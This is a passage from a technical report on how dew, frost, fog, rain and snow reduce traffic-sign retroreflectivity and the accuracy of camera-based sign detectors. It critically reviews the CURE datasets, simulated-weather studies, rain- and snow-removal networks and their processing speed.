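| White, engineering grade | 71 | 29 | 22 | 13 |
| White, high-intensity | 292 | 82 | 95 | 52 |
| White, prismatic | 1,158 | 175 | 178 | 67 |
| Red, high-intensity | 65 | 19 | 20 | 10 |

Across all 12 samples, dew cut retroreflectivity by 41% to 88%, and nearly complete frost cut it by 69% to 95%. The brightest grade lost the largest share but usually remained the brightest. White high-intensity sheeting covered in dew still returned more light than dry engineering-grade sheeting. All the samples met the proposed US minimum levels when dry. Of the 17 levels that Hildebrand and Bergin checked, the sheeting fell below seven under dew and 12 under nearly complete frost.

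Dew dims the colours by similar proportions. The ratio of white to red on high-intensity sheeting was 4.5 when dry and 4.3 under dew, so a stop sign keeps its pattern but looks much darker. A camera could recover some of that brightness with a longer exposure, but this would add motion blur. The likely error is that the system detects the sign late or misses it.

Frost is often patchy. In one of Hildebrand and Bergin's photographs, it covers only the middle of the display. Signs on posts had more uneven coverage than the samples, probably because the post conducts heat to or from the face. Hildebrand and Bergin suggest that patchy frost might make a sign easier to read than an even layer would, since some areas stay bright. Patchy frost could equally be worse for a network that classifies digits, because the edge of a patch adds a false outline.

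Dew and frost typically form on clear, calm nights when the humidity is close to 100%. The air can be transparent while every sign along the road has lost most of its brightness. A vehicle that checks only for fog, rain or snow in the air would therefore miss the problem.

The effect of snow on a sign face at night can be estimated, although Hildebrand and Bergin did not measure it. Even perfectly white snow scatters light like matt paint, with an R_A of about 0.3. White high-intensity sheeting returns roughly 900 times as much, so a thick patch of snow looks black beside it in headlights. By day, the same patch looks white and blends into the face of a speed-limit sign, and if it hides part of a number, it could well cause a misreading. When snow covers the whole sign, the eight-sided outline of a stop sign still suggests what it is, but a speed limit can't be read.

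### Does reflectivity matter more than weather?

Instrument readings show how much light a sign returns but not whether a recogniser can still read it. Seraj and colleagues (2021) tested this with 28 signs along a 750 m test track. The signs had two grades of sheeting, one of them engineering grade, and were in two age groups. The team trained five versions of the YOLOv3 detector on progressively larger sets of images taken in fair weather, then compared them in fair and "inclement" weather and by day and night.

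The system missed older engineering-grade signs most often at night. This is unsurprising, since these signs start with the dimmest sheeting and have had the longest time to wear. Seraj and colleagues concluded that a sign's reflectivity matters more than the weather.

Their results for the last version of the detector make that conclusion hard to accept:

| Weather | Recall | Precision | Missed per 100 signs | False reports per 100 signs |
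|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 98.75% | 71.23% | 1.3 | 40 |
| Inclement | 92.68% | 40.02% | 7.3 | 139 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. In inclement weather, the detector missed nearly six times as many signs and made about three and a half times as many false reports, even though the fall in recall looks small. More than half of its reports in that weather were wrong.

"Inclement" also meant only cloudy or snowy, with no rain or fog, so the test cannot support a general claim about weather. Fog could easily change the comparison. Dry white engineering-grade sheeting returns 24% as much light as high-intensity sheeting. At night, fog with an optical range of 200 m causes about the same loss for a sign 50 m away, and a much greater loss at 100 m. The two losses multiply, so a dim sign in fog returns less light than it would with either loss alone.

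The detector had trained only on fair-weather images, so some of the gap reflects missing training rather than information that the weather destroyed. A detector trained on snowy scenes might have narrowed it. The sample is also small. The two grades and two ages make four groups averaging seven signs each, so one badly placed sign could noticeably change a group's result. 3M Canada, whose parent company makes sheeting, co-funded the work and had a commercial interest in a finding that favours better sheeting.

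The narrower finding, that cameras have more trouble detecting old signs with dim sheeting at night, is still believable and fits the physics. By day, a sign's visibility does not depend on its retroreflectivity, so the comparison with weather could give quite different results.

Independent confirmation is hard to find because tests of recognisers on naturally faded signs appear to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Researchers more often simulate the loss of colour in stored images, which leaves out dead spots, cloudy ink and the difference between a sign's daytime and night-time condition.

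### Finding worn signs with a camera

Highway agencies can reduce the problem by replacing worn signs in time, and FHWA describes several ways to decide when to replace them. Trained inspectors can drive the roads at night and judge the signs by eye, which is fairly quick but subjective. Crews can measure each sign with a handheld instrument, which is objective but slow. An agency can also replace signs at a fixed age or monitor a sample of them. Age is a weak guide, however, since in the Indiana results it explained only a third of the variation among red signs and almost none among white ones.

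A camera on a moving vehicle could in principle measure retroreflectivity at night by rearranging the earlier formula:

R_A = L · d²/I

Calculating R_A requires a camera calibrated so that pixel values give the true brightness L, as well as the distance d and the headlight intensity I toward the sign. A 5% error in distance produces an error of about 10% in R_A. The intensity changes as the sign moves through the beam, and street lamps or other vehicles can add light. Dew could make a good sign look worn, so an agency would want readings from several dry nights before replacing it.

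Another approach is to train a network to estimate retroreflectivity from pictures. Ruganuza, Sulle and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision Framework for Predicting Retroreflectivity of Road Signs*, collected images and measurements of 586 signs in Orangeburg County, South Carolina, and used the 188 whose ages they could establish. One model classified signs as good or bad according to the US minimum levels, and a second, a convolutional network, estimated the retroreflectivity value.

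The first model was right 97% of the time, but it missed all four signs that were below the minimum. The other 127 signs in the results were good, so a program that always answered "good" would also have scored 97%. The paper describes a test set of only 37 signs and doesn't explain how that produced 131 results. Ruganuza and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of bad signs and plan to collect more.

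The second model explained 79% of the variation in retroreflectivity, with an average error of 58. That error is larger than the minimum of 50 for a white speed-limit sign, so the model is unsuitable for deciding whether such a sign passes. The 79% may also overstate how well the model detects wear. White prismatic sheeting can measure over 1,000 and red high-intensity sheeting about 65, so the model could explain much of the variation just by recognising the sheeting's colour and grade.

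Even the handheld instruments that supply the reference values can differ from one another. In the Indiana study, two models gave 276 and 325 for the white parts of the same new stop sign. A camera system doesn't need to be more accurate than that to help a crew choose which signs to check, but it must catch most of the failing ones. Ruganuza and colleagues also photographed signs with a camera built into the handheld instrument, so someone still had to visit and measure every sign. To show that cameras can replace those visits, researchers would need to test them from moving vehicles at night, on roads with far more than four failing signs.

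## How much does simulated bad weather reduce recognition?

Measuring the effect of fog alone on sign recognition requires two images of the same sign, taken from the same spot in the same light, one with fog and one without. Such pairs are rare in real footage, and real test sets are small. Foggy Driving, for example, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Many researchers therefore add weather to clear footage by computer. They then have each sign with and without the weather, can keep the original labels, and can increase the severity in steps.

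*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues, 2025) used the driving simulator CARLA to render the same 254 scenes in clear weather, fog and rain. For real images, the clear ones had to come from one dataset and the foggy and rainy ones from another. The table gives the average precision (AP) on traffic signs of detectors trained only on clear images.

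| Detector | Test images | Clear | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Simulated | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faster R-CNN | Real | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv10, medium | Simulated | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| YOLOv10, medium | Real | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| YOLOv10, nano | Simulated | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv10, nano | Real | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The losses on real images are much larger, but weather may not explain all of them, because the streets and cameras also changed. The bad-weather dataset also had no boxes for signs, so Gurbindo and colleagues derived them from its pixel-by-pixel labels. In the CARLA simulator, only the weather changed, so it must have caused the losses. But that weather was simulated, and its effect depended heavily on the detector. Simulated fog reduced Faster R-CNN's AP by about a third and had no measurable effect on either YOLO model.

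### How the CURE datasets grade severity

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built three linked datasets of traffic signs in simulated bad conditions, all named CURE (Challenging Unreal and Real Environments). The real footage comes from a van that drove through Belgium and took a picture about every metre. The group divided 14,700 of these frames, covering roughly 15 km of road, into 49 videos. It made another 49 videos in a virtual town built with a game engine.

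The group then used Adobe After Effects, a visual-effects program, to degrade the videos in 12 ways. Three simulate weather (rain, snow and haze). The others include a dirty lens, two kinds of blur, too much or too little exposure, noise, loss of colour, and compression (codec) errors that shift parts of the picture.

The group set five severity levels for each condition by eye. Level 1 has no visible effect. At level 5, small, distant signs are almost invisible, though signs close to the camera may still be readable.

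The group judged the levels by eye, so level 3 rain is not necessarily as severe as level 3 haze. Researchers still use the images. For example, *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (2026) uses them, but notes that the dataset does not state how much noise each level contains.

### Classifying cropped signs

*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) tested only classification, on signs already cropped from the scene. Its dataset has 2,206,106 images of 14 types of sign. Real footage supplied only 10,626 of these before the group added any weather, and each physical sign appears in many consecutive frames, so the dataset covers many conditions but not many different signs.

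The group trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clear images and tested them on 3,334 others, each shown in every condition at every level. Six of the classifiers used grey values, colour or histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of edges. The seventh was a small convolutional network.

Severe blur or overexposure reduced every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Codec errors reduced it by at least 30% at level 1 and at least 46% at level 5. Severe loss of colour lowered the accuracy of the colour-based and gradient-based classifiers by at least 10%, but did not affect classifiers that used only grey values. Darkening reduced accuracy by a few per cent at most.

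Simulated rain reduced accuracy most steeply between clear images and level 1, the lightest rain, for the colour-based classifiers, the gradient-based classifiers and the convolutional network. Temel and colleagues acknowledge that even this rain covers a good deal of the sign, although level 1 is meant to leave signs as visible as before.

Haze had surprisingly little effect on most of the classifiers, though the gradient-based ones got steadily worse. The group found its haze model too complex to explain this easily, but the fog formula suggests a reason. All parts of a flat sign are at nearly the same distance, so they share one transmission t, and an even veil turns each brightness J into Jt + A(1 − t). The classifiers' software normalised images by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If it did this for each image separately, the veil cancels out:

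(I − mean of I) / (spread of I) = (J − mean of J) / (spread of J)

Temel and colleagues say darkening did so little harm because of normalisation. Normalisation cannot repair blur, which removes detail, or overexposure, which turns different shades into the same white.

Normalisation would correct real fog less well, because restoring a faded sign's contrast also amplifies the camera's noise. Haze added to a finished picture fades the sign and the picture's original noise together, so normalisation can restore the sign without raising the noise above its original level. The small losses in CURE-TSR's haze therefore probably understate the losses for a real camera in fog.

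### Finding signs in whole scenes

A vehicle must also find the sign. Temel, Alshawi and colleagues tested this in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), using the full videos of the CURE-TSD dataset, which has 5,733 videos and 1.7 million frames. The group released the dataset through a 2017 student competition with 19 teams and later analysed the four best programs. The training videos included all the simulated conditions, so these results are for programs that could train for the weather.

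| Team | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| PolyUTS | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Markovians | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| IIP | 0.41 | 0.25 |

These scores cover all conditions and levels together. The winning program identified the condition and applied a matching restoration method before looking for signs, but it still missed about two thirds of them. On average, severe conditions lowered precision by 0.17 and recall by 0.28.

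Recall fell as severity rose for all four programs. Precision changed less regularly, and IIP's was highest near severity level 3. The effect of each condition also varied between programs. IIP had its lowest recall in rain, while Markovians did worst in haze.

Temel and colleagues then scored the four programs on signs up to a given size. All four did better as the size limit rose, but their ranking changed. Markovians, which came third, beat PolyUTS on signs no more than 60 pixels across, although PolyUTS had the higher recall overall. With the camera used in this report's earlier examples, a sign is that small until the vehicle is about 33 m away, so a vehicle that needs early warning might be better off with Markovians.

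### Why the 68% loss of recall is hard to interpret

The third dataset, CURE-TSD-Real, contains only the real footage. Its 2,989 videos are the 49 originals and 60 degraded versions of each. Temel and colleagues used it to examine the competition's two best programs, Neurons and PolyUTS, more closely. The average losses of 29% in precision and 68% in recall mentioned earlier come from this test, and the table breaks them down.

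| Condition | Recall, Neurons | Recall, PolyUTS | Loss of average precision | Loss of average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.29 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Rain | 0.00 | 0.05 | 55% | 87% |
| Haze | 0.00 | 0.07 | 11% | 79% |
| Snow | 0.04 | 0.06 | 11% | 72% |
| Dirty lens | 0.04 | 0.07 | 28% | 71% |
| Loss of colour | 0.00 | 0.07 | 32% | 82% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.03 | 0.08 | 18% | 70% |
| Overexposure | 0.01 | 0.02 | 71% | 92% |
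| Darkening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 19% | 41% |

The 68% loss is an average of two programs and isn't typical of either. It mostly reflects Neurons, which lost 80% of its recall on average and found practically no signs in rain or haze. PolyUTS lost only 22%, but its recall was already low, at 7% in clear weather.

The programs scored much lower on CURE-TSD-Real, even in clear weather, than they had in the competition, probably in part because the scoring rules differed. In the competition, a predicted box counted as correct if the overlap covered more than half of the smaller box. For CURE-TSD-Real, the group required an intersection over union of at least 0.5. A predicted box that surrounds a sign and is twice as wide and twice as high scores a perfect 1 under the competition's rule, but its intersection over union is only 0.25. The programs may therefore have found many of the "missed" signs but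 drawn the boxes too loosely.

When a filter removed the colour from the whole picture, Neurons found no signs, while PolyUTS did about as well as before. A detector like Neurons might struggle with a stop sign that has faded to pink, but the test doesn't show this directly, because the scene around a faded sign still has its normal colours.

Every condition reduced recall by more than precision, which suggests that bad weather mostly makes detectors miss signs and only sometimes makes them report signs that aren't there. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection that also compared identical scenes with and without simulated weather, found the same pattern. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, but the share of false reports hardly changed.

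### Linking errors to the frequency spectrum

Temel and colleagues also looked for an image property that would predict these losses. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped patterns. Broad stripes (low frequencies) represent gradual changes in brightness, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) represent edges and fine detail such as digits.

For each degraded frame, the group subtracted the matching clear frame pixel by pixel, which left only what the condition had changed. If R is this difference, the group calculated

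log |F(|R|)|

where F is the Fourier transform. The result is a map showing how strongly the condition altered each frequency. Different conditions left different patterns. Vertical rain streaks produced a strong horizontal band, for example, and a dirty lens produced a grainy texture. When the group combined rain with overexposure, the more severe of the two largely determined the pattern.

The group then averaged each map into a single number and compared it with the programs' scores. The programs generally did worse when the number was larger. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.85 for recall and 0.64 for precision.

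This is weaker evidence than it seems. The group calculated the correlation within each condition, across its severity levels, and then averaged the results. A higher level changes the image more and also makes signs harder to find, so almost any measure of change would correlate strongly with recall. If the spectral number rises at every level, it ranks the videos in the same order as the level numbers 1 to 5 and predicts recall no better than they do.

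The maps also show almost identical patterns for darkening and overexposure, partly because the formula ignores whether a pixel became brighter or darker. Yet darkening reduced recall by 41% and overexposure reduced it by 92%.

A moving vehicle could not use the method because it has no clear picture of the same view to subtract. Temel and colleagues suggest it could work for a fixed camera, which can photograph the same scene on a clear day.

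### More recent simulations

The programs in the CURE competition date from 2017, and detectors have improved since then. *Traffic Sign Detection Related to Weather Variations* (2026) tested YOLOv8, a newer detector, on real clear-weather video with simulated rain and snow. The simulation included falling drops and flakes, motion blur, lens distortion and reduced visibility. Detection still declined markedly in both rain and snow. Snow also made signs harder to detect by covering them and lowering their contrast. Detection declined less for signs with strong contrast and a distinctive shape than for signs with fine detail or weak colour contrast, as expected from the physics of scattering.

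Zhao and colleagues built the "low-clarity" test in TS-1M, the collection of more than a million sign images, from every crop smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. They did not grade the images by weather. ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, correctly classified 93% of the full test set and 88% of these small signs. The difference mainly shows the effect of distance and low resolution.

### How far does simulated weather resemble the real thing?

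CURE's haze is the least realistic of its three kinds of weather. To make it, the group placed a grey ellipse by hand over the most distant point in the picture and faded it towards the edges. It then blurred the picture, adjusted its exposure, brightness and contrast, and covered it with an even grey layer of 10% to 50% opacity. None of these steps uses the distance to the sign.

Real fog could make a nearby sign easier to detect than CURE's simulated haze does, and a distant sign much harder. In real fog with an optical range of 200 m, a sign 30 m away keeps 64% of its contrast, while trees behind it, 300 m away, keep about 1%, so the clutter around the sign almost disappears. CURE's haze veils the sign and the trees almost equally because they are in the same part of the picture, so the clutter remains.

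The simulated rain and snow leave out most of what happens at the windscreen, such as wipers crossing the view and spray from lorries. The snow videos assume a camera outside the vehicle with no glass in front of it.

The simulated vehicle also doesn't slow down for bad weather as real drivers do, since every version of a video has the same 300 frames. Lazar and colleagues found that their system missed fewer signs in moderate rain and heavy snow than in clear weather, and they attribute this to lower speeds, which give the tracker more frames of each sign.

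Researchers have since tried to base the severity of simulated weather on real measurements. *FogDrive* sets its three fog densities by optical range, but warns that results still need checking in real fog. *CrowdCC* (2026), which tests programs that count people in crowds, requires each level of its simulated rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real photographs on selected measures of appearance. It cautions that this does not show whether the programs would rank the same in real weather.

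### Which results carry over to real weather?

Temel and colleagues argue that simulators can predict how reliable a program will be on real roads. They cite the close match between their results on real and virtual footage, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for recall and 0.78 for precision. But they added the weather to both kinds of footage with the same software, After Effects. The match therefore shows that a virtual town can stand in for Belgian streets, but doesn't show whether simulated rain affects recognition in the same way as real rain.

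Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the more useful comparison with real weather in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested many networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear images. They compared the networks' scores on artificially degraded images with their scores on real photographs of bad conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the artificial scores predict the real ones perfectly.

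| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 conditions | All bad conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |

In a test on a task other than sign recognition, simulated snow predicted well which networks would cope with real snow, even though the simulated and real images looked different to a person. Simulated fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, explaining only about 12% of the variation in scores. Simulated frost predicted it better. The simulated fog was a general-purpose image effect, so fog calculated from the distance to objects in the scene might do better. Some of the agreement between simulated and real scores probably reflects the networks' general quality, because a better network tends to score higher on any set of images.

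With those reservations, a simulated test can help an engineer choose between detectors. Gurbindo and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN performed best, followed by the medium YOLO model and then the nano model, in clear weather, fog and rain, on both simulated and real images. The ranking of weather conditions was less consistent, as Faster R-CNN did worse in fog than in rain on simulated images but worse in rain than in fog on real ones.

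Blur should also harm classification on real roads, because an out-of-focus lens destroys fine detail much as a blur filter does. A 27% loss is less likely there, because few working cameras would be as far out of focus as CURE's level 5 lens blur. That blur has a radius of 10 pixels, so it spreads each point over a disc 20 pixels wide, as wide as the whole sign at 100 m in the earlier examples. Blur may harm detection less than classification. PolyUTS found slightly more signs in blurred videos than in clear ones, though its precision fell by 17%.

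Simulation is least reliable for predicting absolute accuracy in real fog. Fog calculated from distance is more realistic than CURE's haze, but *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* found that detectors trained only on such fog did slightly worse in real fog than one trained on clear images. CURE's haze levels do not correspond to an optical range, so its scores cannot show how many signs a vehicle would miss when visibility drops to 200 m.

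## Can rain and snow be filtered out of the image?

Software can remove much of the falling rain and snow from a picture, because streaks and flakes cover each pixel only briefly. It can fill in the covered pixels from neighbouring frames or estimate them from a single frame. Drops on the lens are harder to remove because they stay in place and can hide a sign completely.

### Comparing frames over time

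A rain streak usually covers a pixel for one frame, so a program can remove it by replacing the pixel's value with the median, or middle value, from several successive frames. Suppose a pixel inside a black digit measures 30, 31, 57, 31 and 29 in five frames, with a streak crossing it in the third. The median is 31, which replaces the 57. The mean, about 36, would keep a fifth of the streak's extra light.

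Researchers were using the temporal median to remove falling snow by 1999, according to *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance* (Bahnsen and Moeslund, 2018). The method takes each pixel's median value over five frames, so it fails when streaks cover the pixel in at least three of them. If each pixel has a 10% chance of being under a streak in any frame, that happens to about 1% of pixels, but at 30% it happens to 16%. The method also has to wait for two later frames, which takes 67 ms at 30 frames a second.

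A median changes every pixel, including those that no streak has touched. Garg and Nayar's method first looks for streaks and then repairs only those pixels. With Iₙ as a pixel's brightness in frame n, a candidate must satisfy

Iₙ − Iₙ₋₁ = Iₙ − Iₙ₊₁ ≥ 3

In the example, both differences are 26, so the pixel is a candidate. The program then checks that the added brightness varies along the streak as raindrop physics predicts, and that the candidates over 30 frames line up in one direction. It replaces each confirmed pixel with the average of its values in the frames before and after, which is 31 here.

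### What vehicle motion does to the alignment

Taking the median assumes that the pixel shows the same part of the scene in every frame. At 30 m/s and 30 frames a second, a vehicle moves 1 m between frames. With the camera of the earlier examples, a sign 50 m ahead and 4 m to the side shifts by nearly 5 pixels per frame, while the strokes of its digits are only about two pixels wide. A pixel on a stroke in the middle frame might measure 180, 180, 30, 180 and 180 over five frames. The median is 180, so the filter erases that part of the digit.

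The program must first align the frames. A single shift for the whole picture is not enough, because near objects move farther between frames than distant ones in the same part of the image. Trees 300 m away move by less than one pixel per frame. *Robust Video Content Alignment and Compensation for Clear Vision Through the Rain* (2018) lists this difference among the main obstacles, along with objects that move by themselves and streaks that interfere with the matching. Poor motion compensation can also leave flickering ghost images of moving objects, as *Towards Safer Transportation* (2021) describes for traffic video.

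In *Robust Video Content Alignment and Compensation for Rain Removal* (2018), Chen, Tan and colleagues aligned small pieces of the picture separately. Their program cuts each frame into about 300 patches of similar adjoining pixels and searches for each patch in the two frames before and the two after. It marks a pixel as rain if it is brighter than its counterparts in at least three of those frames. It then repeats the search without the rainy pixels and averages the best matches. The average is slightly blurred because the matches are never perfect, so a small convolutional network restores the fine detail.

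They filmed from a vehicle travelling at 20 to 30 km/h, added artificial rain, and compared each result with the original clean video. Their measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference in grey level between the two images. A higher PSNR is better, and a gain of 6 dB means the typical error has halved.

| Video | PSNR | Typical error in grey levels |
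|---|---|---|
| Rain left in | 29.3 dB | 8.7 |
| Older video filter (matrix decomposition) | 25.5 dB | 13.6 |
| Network working on single frames | 30.2 dB | 7.9 |
| Patch alignment and averaging only | 28.4 dB | 9.7 |
| Patch alignment plus network | 33.2 dB | 5.6 |

The older video filter made the rainy video worse. Its output scored 2.0 dB below the untreated video when the camera only panned and 3.8 dB below when the camera was on a moving vehicle, so the vehicle's motion was only part of the reason. Chen and colleagues also tested speeds of up to 50 km/h, about half of motorway speed, and found that their own method's scores fell as the alignment got worse.

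A sign is flat and small, so a program that already tracks it could align just that region, which is easier than aligning the whole image. But the program would first have to find the sign through the rain, and the alignment would still have to be accurate to about a pixel.

### Removing streaks from a single frame

In *Automatic Single-Image-Based Rain Streaks Removal via Image Decomposition*, Kang, Lin and Fu (2011) pointed out that a moving camera can seriously degrade video methods, and proposed working on one frame at a time. Their program first applies a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar brightness to produce a smooth layer with only broad areas and strong edges. Subtracting this layer from the original leaves a detail layer, which contains the streaks and fine texture.

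The program then cuts the detail layer into small patches and builds a dictionary of patterns that combine to reproduce them. It sorts these patterns into two groups by the directions of their edges. Rain streaks in one picture fall in nearly the same direction, so the program treats the group with the more uniform edge directions as rain. Finally, it rebuilds the detail layer without the rain patterns and adds it to the smooth layer.

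Kang and colleagues state that this preserves most of the original detail, but thin parts of a sign are at risk. On the sign faded by fog, the digits were only 34 levels darker than the face. A thin vertical stroke and a rain streak both differ little from their surroundings there, so the bilateral filter smooths both away. The detail layer then holds both as narrow upright lines, with values of −34 for the stroke and perhaps +28 for the streak. If the program classes both as rain, the restored sign has a blank where the stroke was. Fresh black digits in clear air are safer because a difference of 150 levels mostly stays in the smooth layer.

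A rule that removes only bright lines would leave black digits intact, but it could erase narrow white borders and the upright strokes of the T and P in a stop sign's white lettering.

Bahnsen and Moeslund found in their own trials of this method that the program could class every pattern as rain and return an empty picture. Related methods treat the image as a background plus a rain layer (I = B + R) and add mathematical assumptions to separate the two. Researchers disagree about whether to require the rain layer or the background to be mostly zeros. Real scenes need not fit either assumption, so texture ends up in the rain layer and streaks stay in the background.

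### Networks that learn from pairs of images

A restoration network takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel in a rainy image and outputs an image of the same size. Training it requires pairs of images that differ only in the weather. Researchers usually make these pairs by adding a layer of rain streaks S to a clean image B, which gives the rainy image O = B + S. Training then brings the network's output for O as close as possible to B.

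"Close" usually means a small average difference per pixel, either absolute or squared. Qu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherRemover*, used a loss that combines the two:

L = √(e² + c²) − c

Here e is the overall difference between the output and the clean image, and c is a constant set to 0.03. The loss behaves like a squared error when e is small and grows in proportion to e when e is large. The network outputs a correction and adds it to the rainy image instead of generating the whole image. The loss has no term for signs or their meaning.

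Three designs are common:

- In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends mainly on its surroundings. This design is fast, but a large flake or a wide band of rain can fill the area it takes into account.
- A transformer compares each location with many others and takes a weighted average of what it finds, with more weight on similar places. It can use a clean stretch of a sign's border to repair a damaged one. Comparing every pixel of a 640 × 480 image with every other would take about 94 billion comparisons. Qu and colleagues first condense the image to a 7 × 7 grid for this step, which cuts the number to 15 million.
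- A diffusion network starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the rainy image. Each step requires another run of the network, so it is by far the slowest.

Qu and colleagues compared these designs on artificial snow, real drops on glass, and artificial rain with fog. The table gives PSNR in dB.

| Network | Snow | Drops on glass | Rain with fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast convolutional networks (a different one for each task) | 30.2 | 31.2 | 28.0 |
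| Restormer, a transformer | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| Diffusion networks | 30.4 | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| WeatherRemover, a transformer | 32.3 | 33.0 | 32.6 |
| WeatherRemover, one network for all three | 30.9 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

WeatherRemover's designers ran the comparison, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The ranking also depends on the measure. On snow, a small convolutional network called ConvIR-B scored 1.7 dB lower than WeatherRemover but slightly higher on structural similarity (SSIM), at 0.931 versus 0.927. SSIM compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

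Neither measure reliably shows whether a sign is still readable, because both average over the whole image. Suppose a network erased both digits from a speed-limit sign 100 m away in a 1920 × 1080 image. About 40 pixels would be wrong by 150 levels each, but this would lower a PSNR of 33 dB by less than 0.1 dB.

### One network for several kinds of weather

A vehicle with separate networks for rain, snow and fog must first identify the weather, but heavy rain often comes with fog. All-in-one networks avoid this problem by training on a mixture of weather conditions. TransWeather, an early example, learns a set of internal codes for types of weather. Galshetwar and colleagues describe later designs that generate a prompt from the image or send the image to specialised sub-networks.

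Using one network for all three tasks is convenient but gives somewhat worse images. In the table above, WeatherRemover scores between 1.0 and 1.5 dB lower when used this way, and a drop of 1.4 dB makes the typical error about 17% larger. The tasks can interfere with one another during training. Galshetwar and colleagues also report that these networks still generalise poorly to weather, or combinations of weather, that they have not been trained on.

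### When the drop or flake hides the sign

A drop can stay on the lens for seconds or minutes, according to Bahnsen and Moeslund, so a temporal median can't remove it. If the drop turns a pixel from 30 to about 140 in all five frames, the median is also about 140.

A vehicle's motion helps here, since the scene moves behind the drop. *Feature-Aligned Video Raindrop Removal with Temporal Constraints* (2022) presents a method that aligns neighbouring frames and uses them to fill in the background hidden by the drop. But a sign takes well over a second to pass behind the 5 mm drop described earlier, so the program would have to go back dozens of frames, to when the sign was smaller. A tracker that stores its earlier reading of the sign has the same information, without the risk of a badly pasted image.

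How well a network can restore a sign from a single frame depends on how much of the sign's light gets past the drop. If a blurred drop covers 70% of the light path, 45 of the original 150 levels of contrast remain, and a network can amplify them. If the drop covers the whole path, the image holds no information about the digits, and the network can only fill in something plausible.

The way a network fills in a hidden part of a sign depends on the loss function used to train it. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (30) or white (180). The value with the smallest expected squared error is 105, a grey, so a network trained to minimise that error tends to turn the digit into a smudge. Diffusion networks and networks trained to produce realistic pictures tend to produce one of the two likely values instead, and can generate a crisp digit that was never there. If 50 signs were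 more common than 80 signs in the training images, that digit may well be a 5. The smudge is safer for a vehicle, because a recogniser is more likely to give it a low score. Galshetwar and colleagues warn that even minor artefacts can change the meaning of a speed-limit sign, and they call for tests of whether restored signs are read correctly.

A method can score high on removing lens drops and still make such errors. The standard collection pairs photographs taken through a dry sheet of glass with photographs taken through a sprayed one. It has 861 pairs for training, and the test set that Qu and colleagues used has 58. Much of each picture is free of drops, which raises the average score.

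Heavy snow is intermediate between the two cases. A single-frame network has to fill in whatever a large flake hides with made-up detail, but a video method can usually recover the real detail from the next frame. On real low-resolution photographs of dense snow, WeatherRemover removed the large flakes only partly and left many traces of the smaller ones. Snow stuck to the lens acts like an opaque drop, and the practical remedy is to clean the lens.

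### Can the processing keep up with the camera?

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces one every 33 ms. Older filtering methods were far too slow to process each frame in that time. On 640 × 480 images, Bahnsen and Moeslund measured 0.81 seconds per frame for Garg and Nayar's method and 79 seconds for the dictionary method of Kang and colleagues. The patch-alignment method took about 3.3 seconds.

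The figures below come from Qu and colleagues, from Galshetwar and colleagues, and from *Global Modeling Matters* (2025), which presents the network PW-FNet.

| Network | Image size in pixels | Time per image | Frame intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocalNet, convolutional | About 640 × 640 | 10 ms | 0.3 |
| WGWS, several kinds of weather | 256 × 256 | 30 ms | 0.9 |
| PW-FNet | 512 × 512 | 56 ms | 1.7 |
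| WeatherRemover, transformer | About 640 × 640 | 110 ms | 3.3 |
| NeRD-Rain | 512 × 512 | 419 ms | 13 |
| WeatherDiff, diffusion | About 640 × 640 | Over 10 s | Over 300 |

Only the first two fit into a frame interval, and only on small images. A 1920 × 1080 frame has about five times as many pixels as a 640 × 640 one and 32 times as many as a 256 × 256 one. If processing time grows in proportion, FocalNet would need about 50 ms and WGWS nearly a second. Halving the frame's width first would save time, but it would also shrink a sign 100 m away from 20 pixels to 10.

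Published running times are also rough. For the convolutional network MPRNet, Qu and colleagues report 0.02 seconds and Galshetwar and colleagues report 0.53 seconds. Qu and colleagues used a desktop graphics card, the RTX 3090, whereas a vehicle's computer must also run its detector and planner. Galshetwar and colleagues call three networks practically ready for real-time use because they take less than a second, but a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 30 m in one second.

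A slow network delays each reading and reduces the number of frames. At 110 ms per image, WeatherRemover could restore about nine frames a second, so the tracker would have fewer than a third of the usual readings to combine. With a diffusion network, a vehicle at 30 m/s would travel more than 300 m before the first image was ready, and would be long past any sign in it. Dedicated hardware can speed up simpler methods. Galshetwar and colleagues mention a snow filter that ran in real time at 640 × 480 on a chip configured for that one task.

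### Why synthetic rain is a poor teacher

One collection of real rain has 29,500 aligned pairs of images, but the cameras stood on tripods, so none show rain from a moving vehicle. Most training sets are therefore synthetic. Snow100K consists of 100,000 ordinary photographs with snowflakes drawn over them, and the makers of several rain collections added the streaks in Photoshop.

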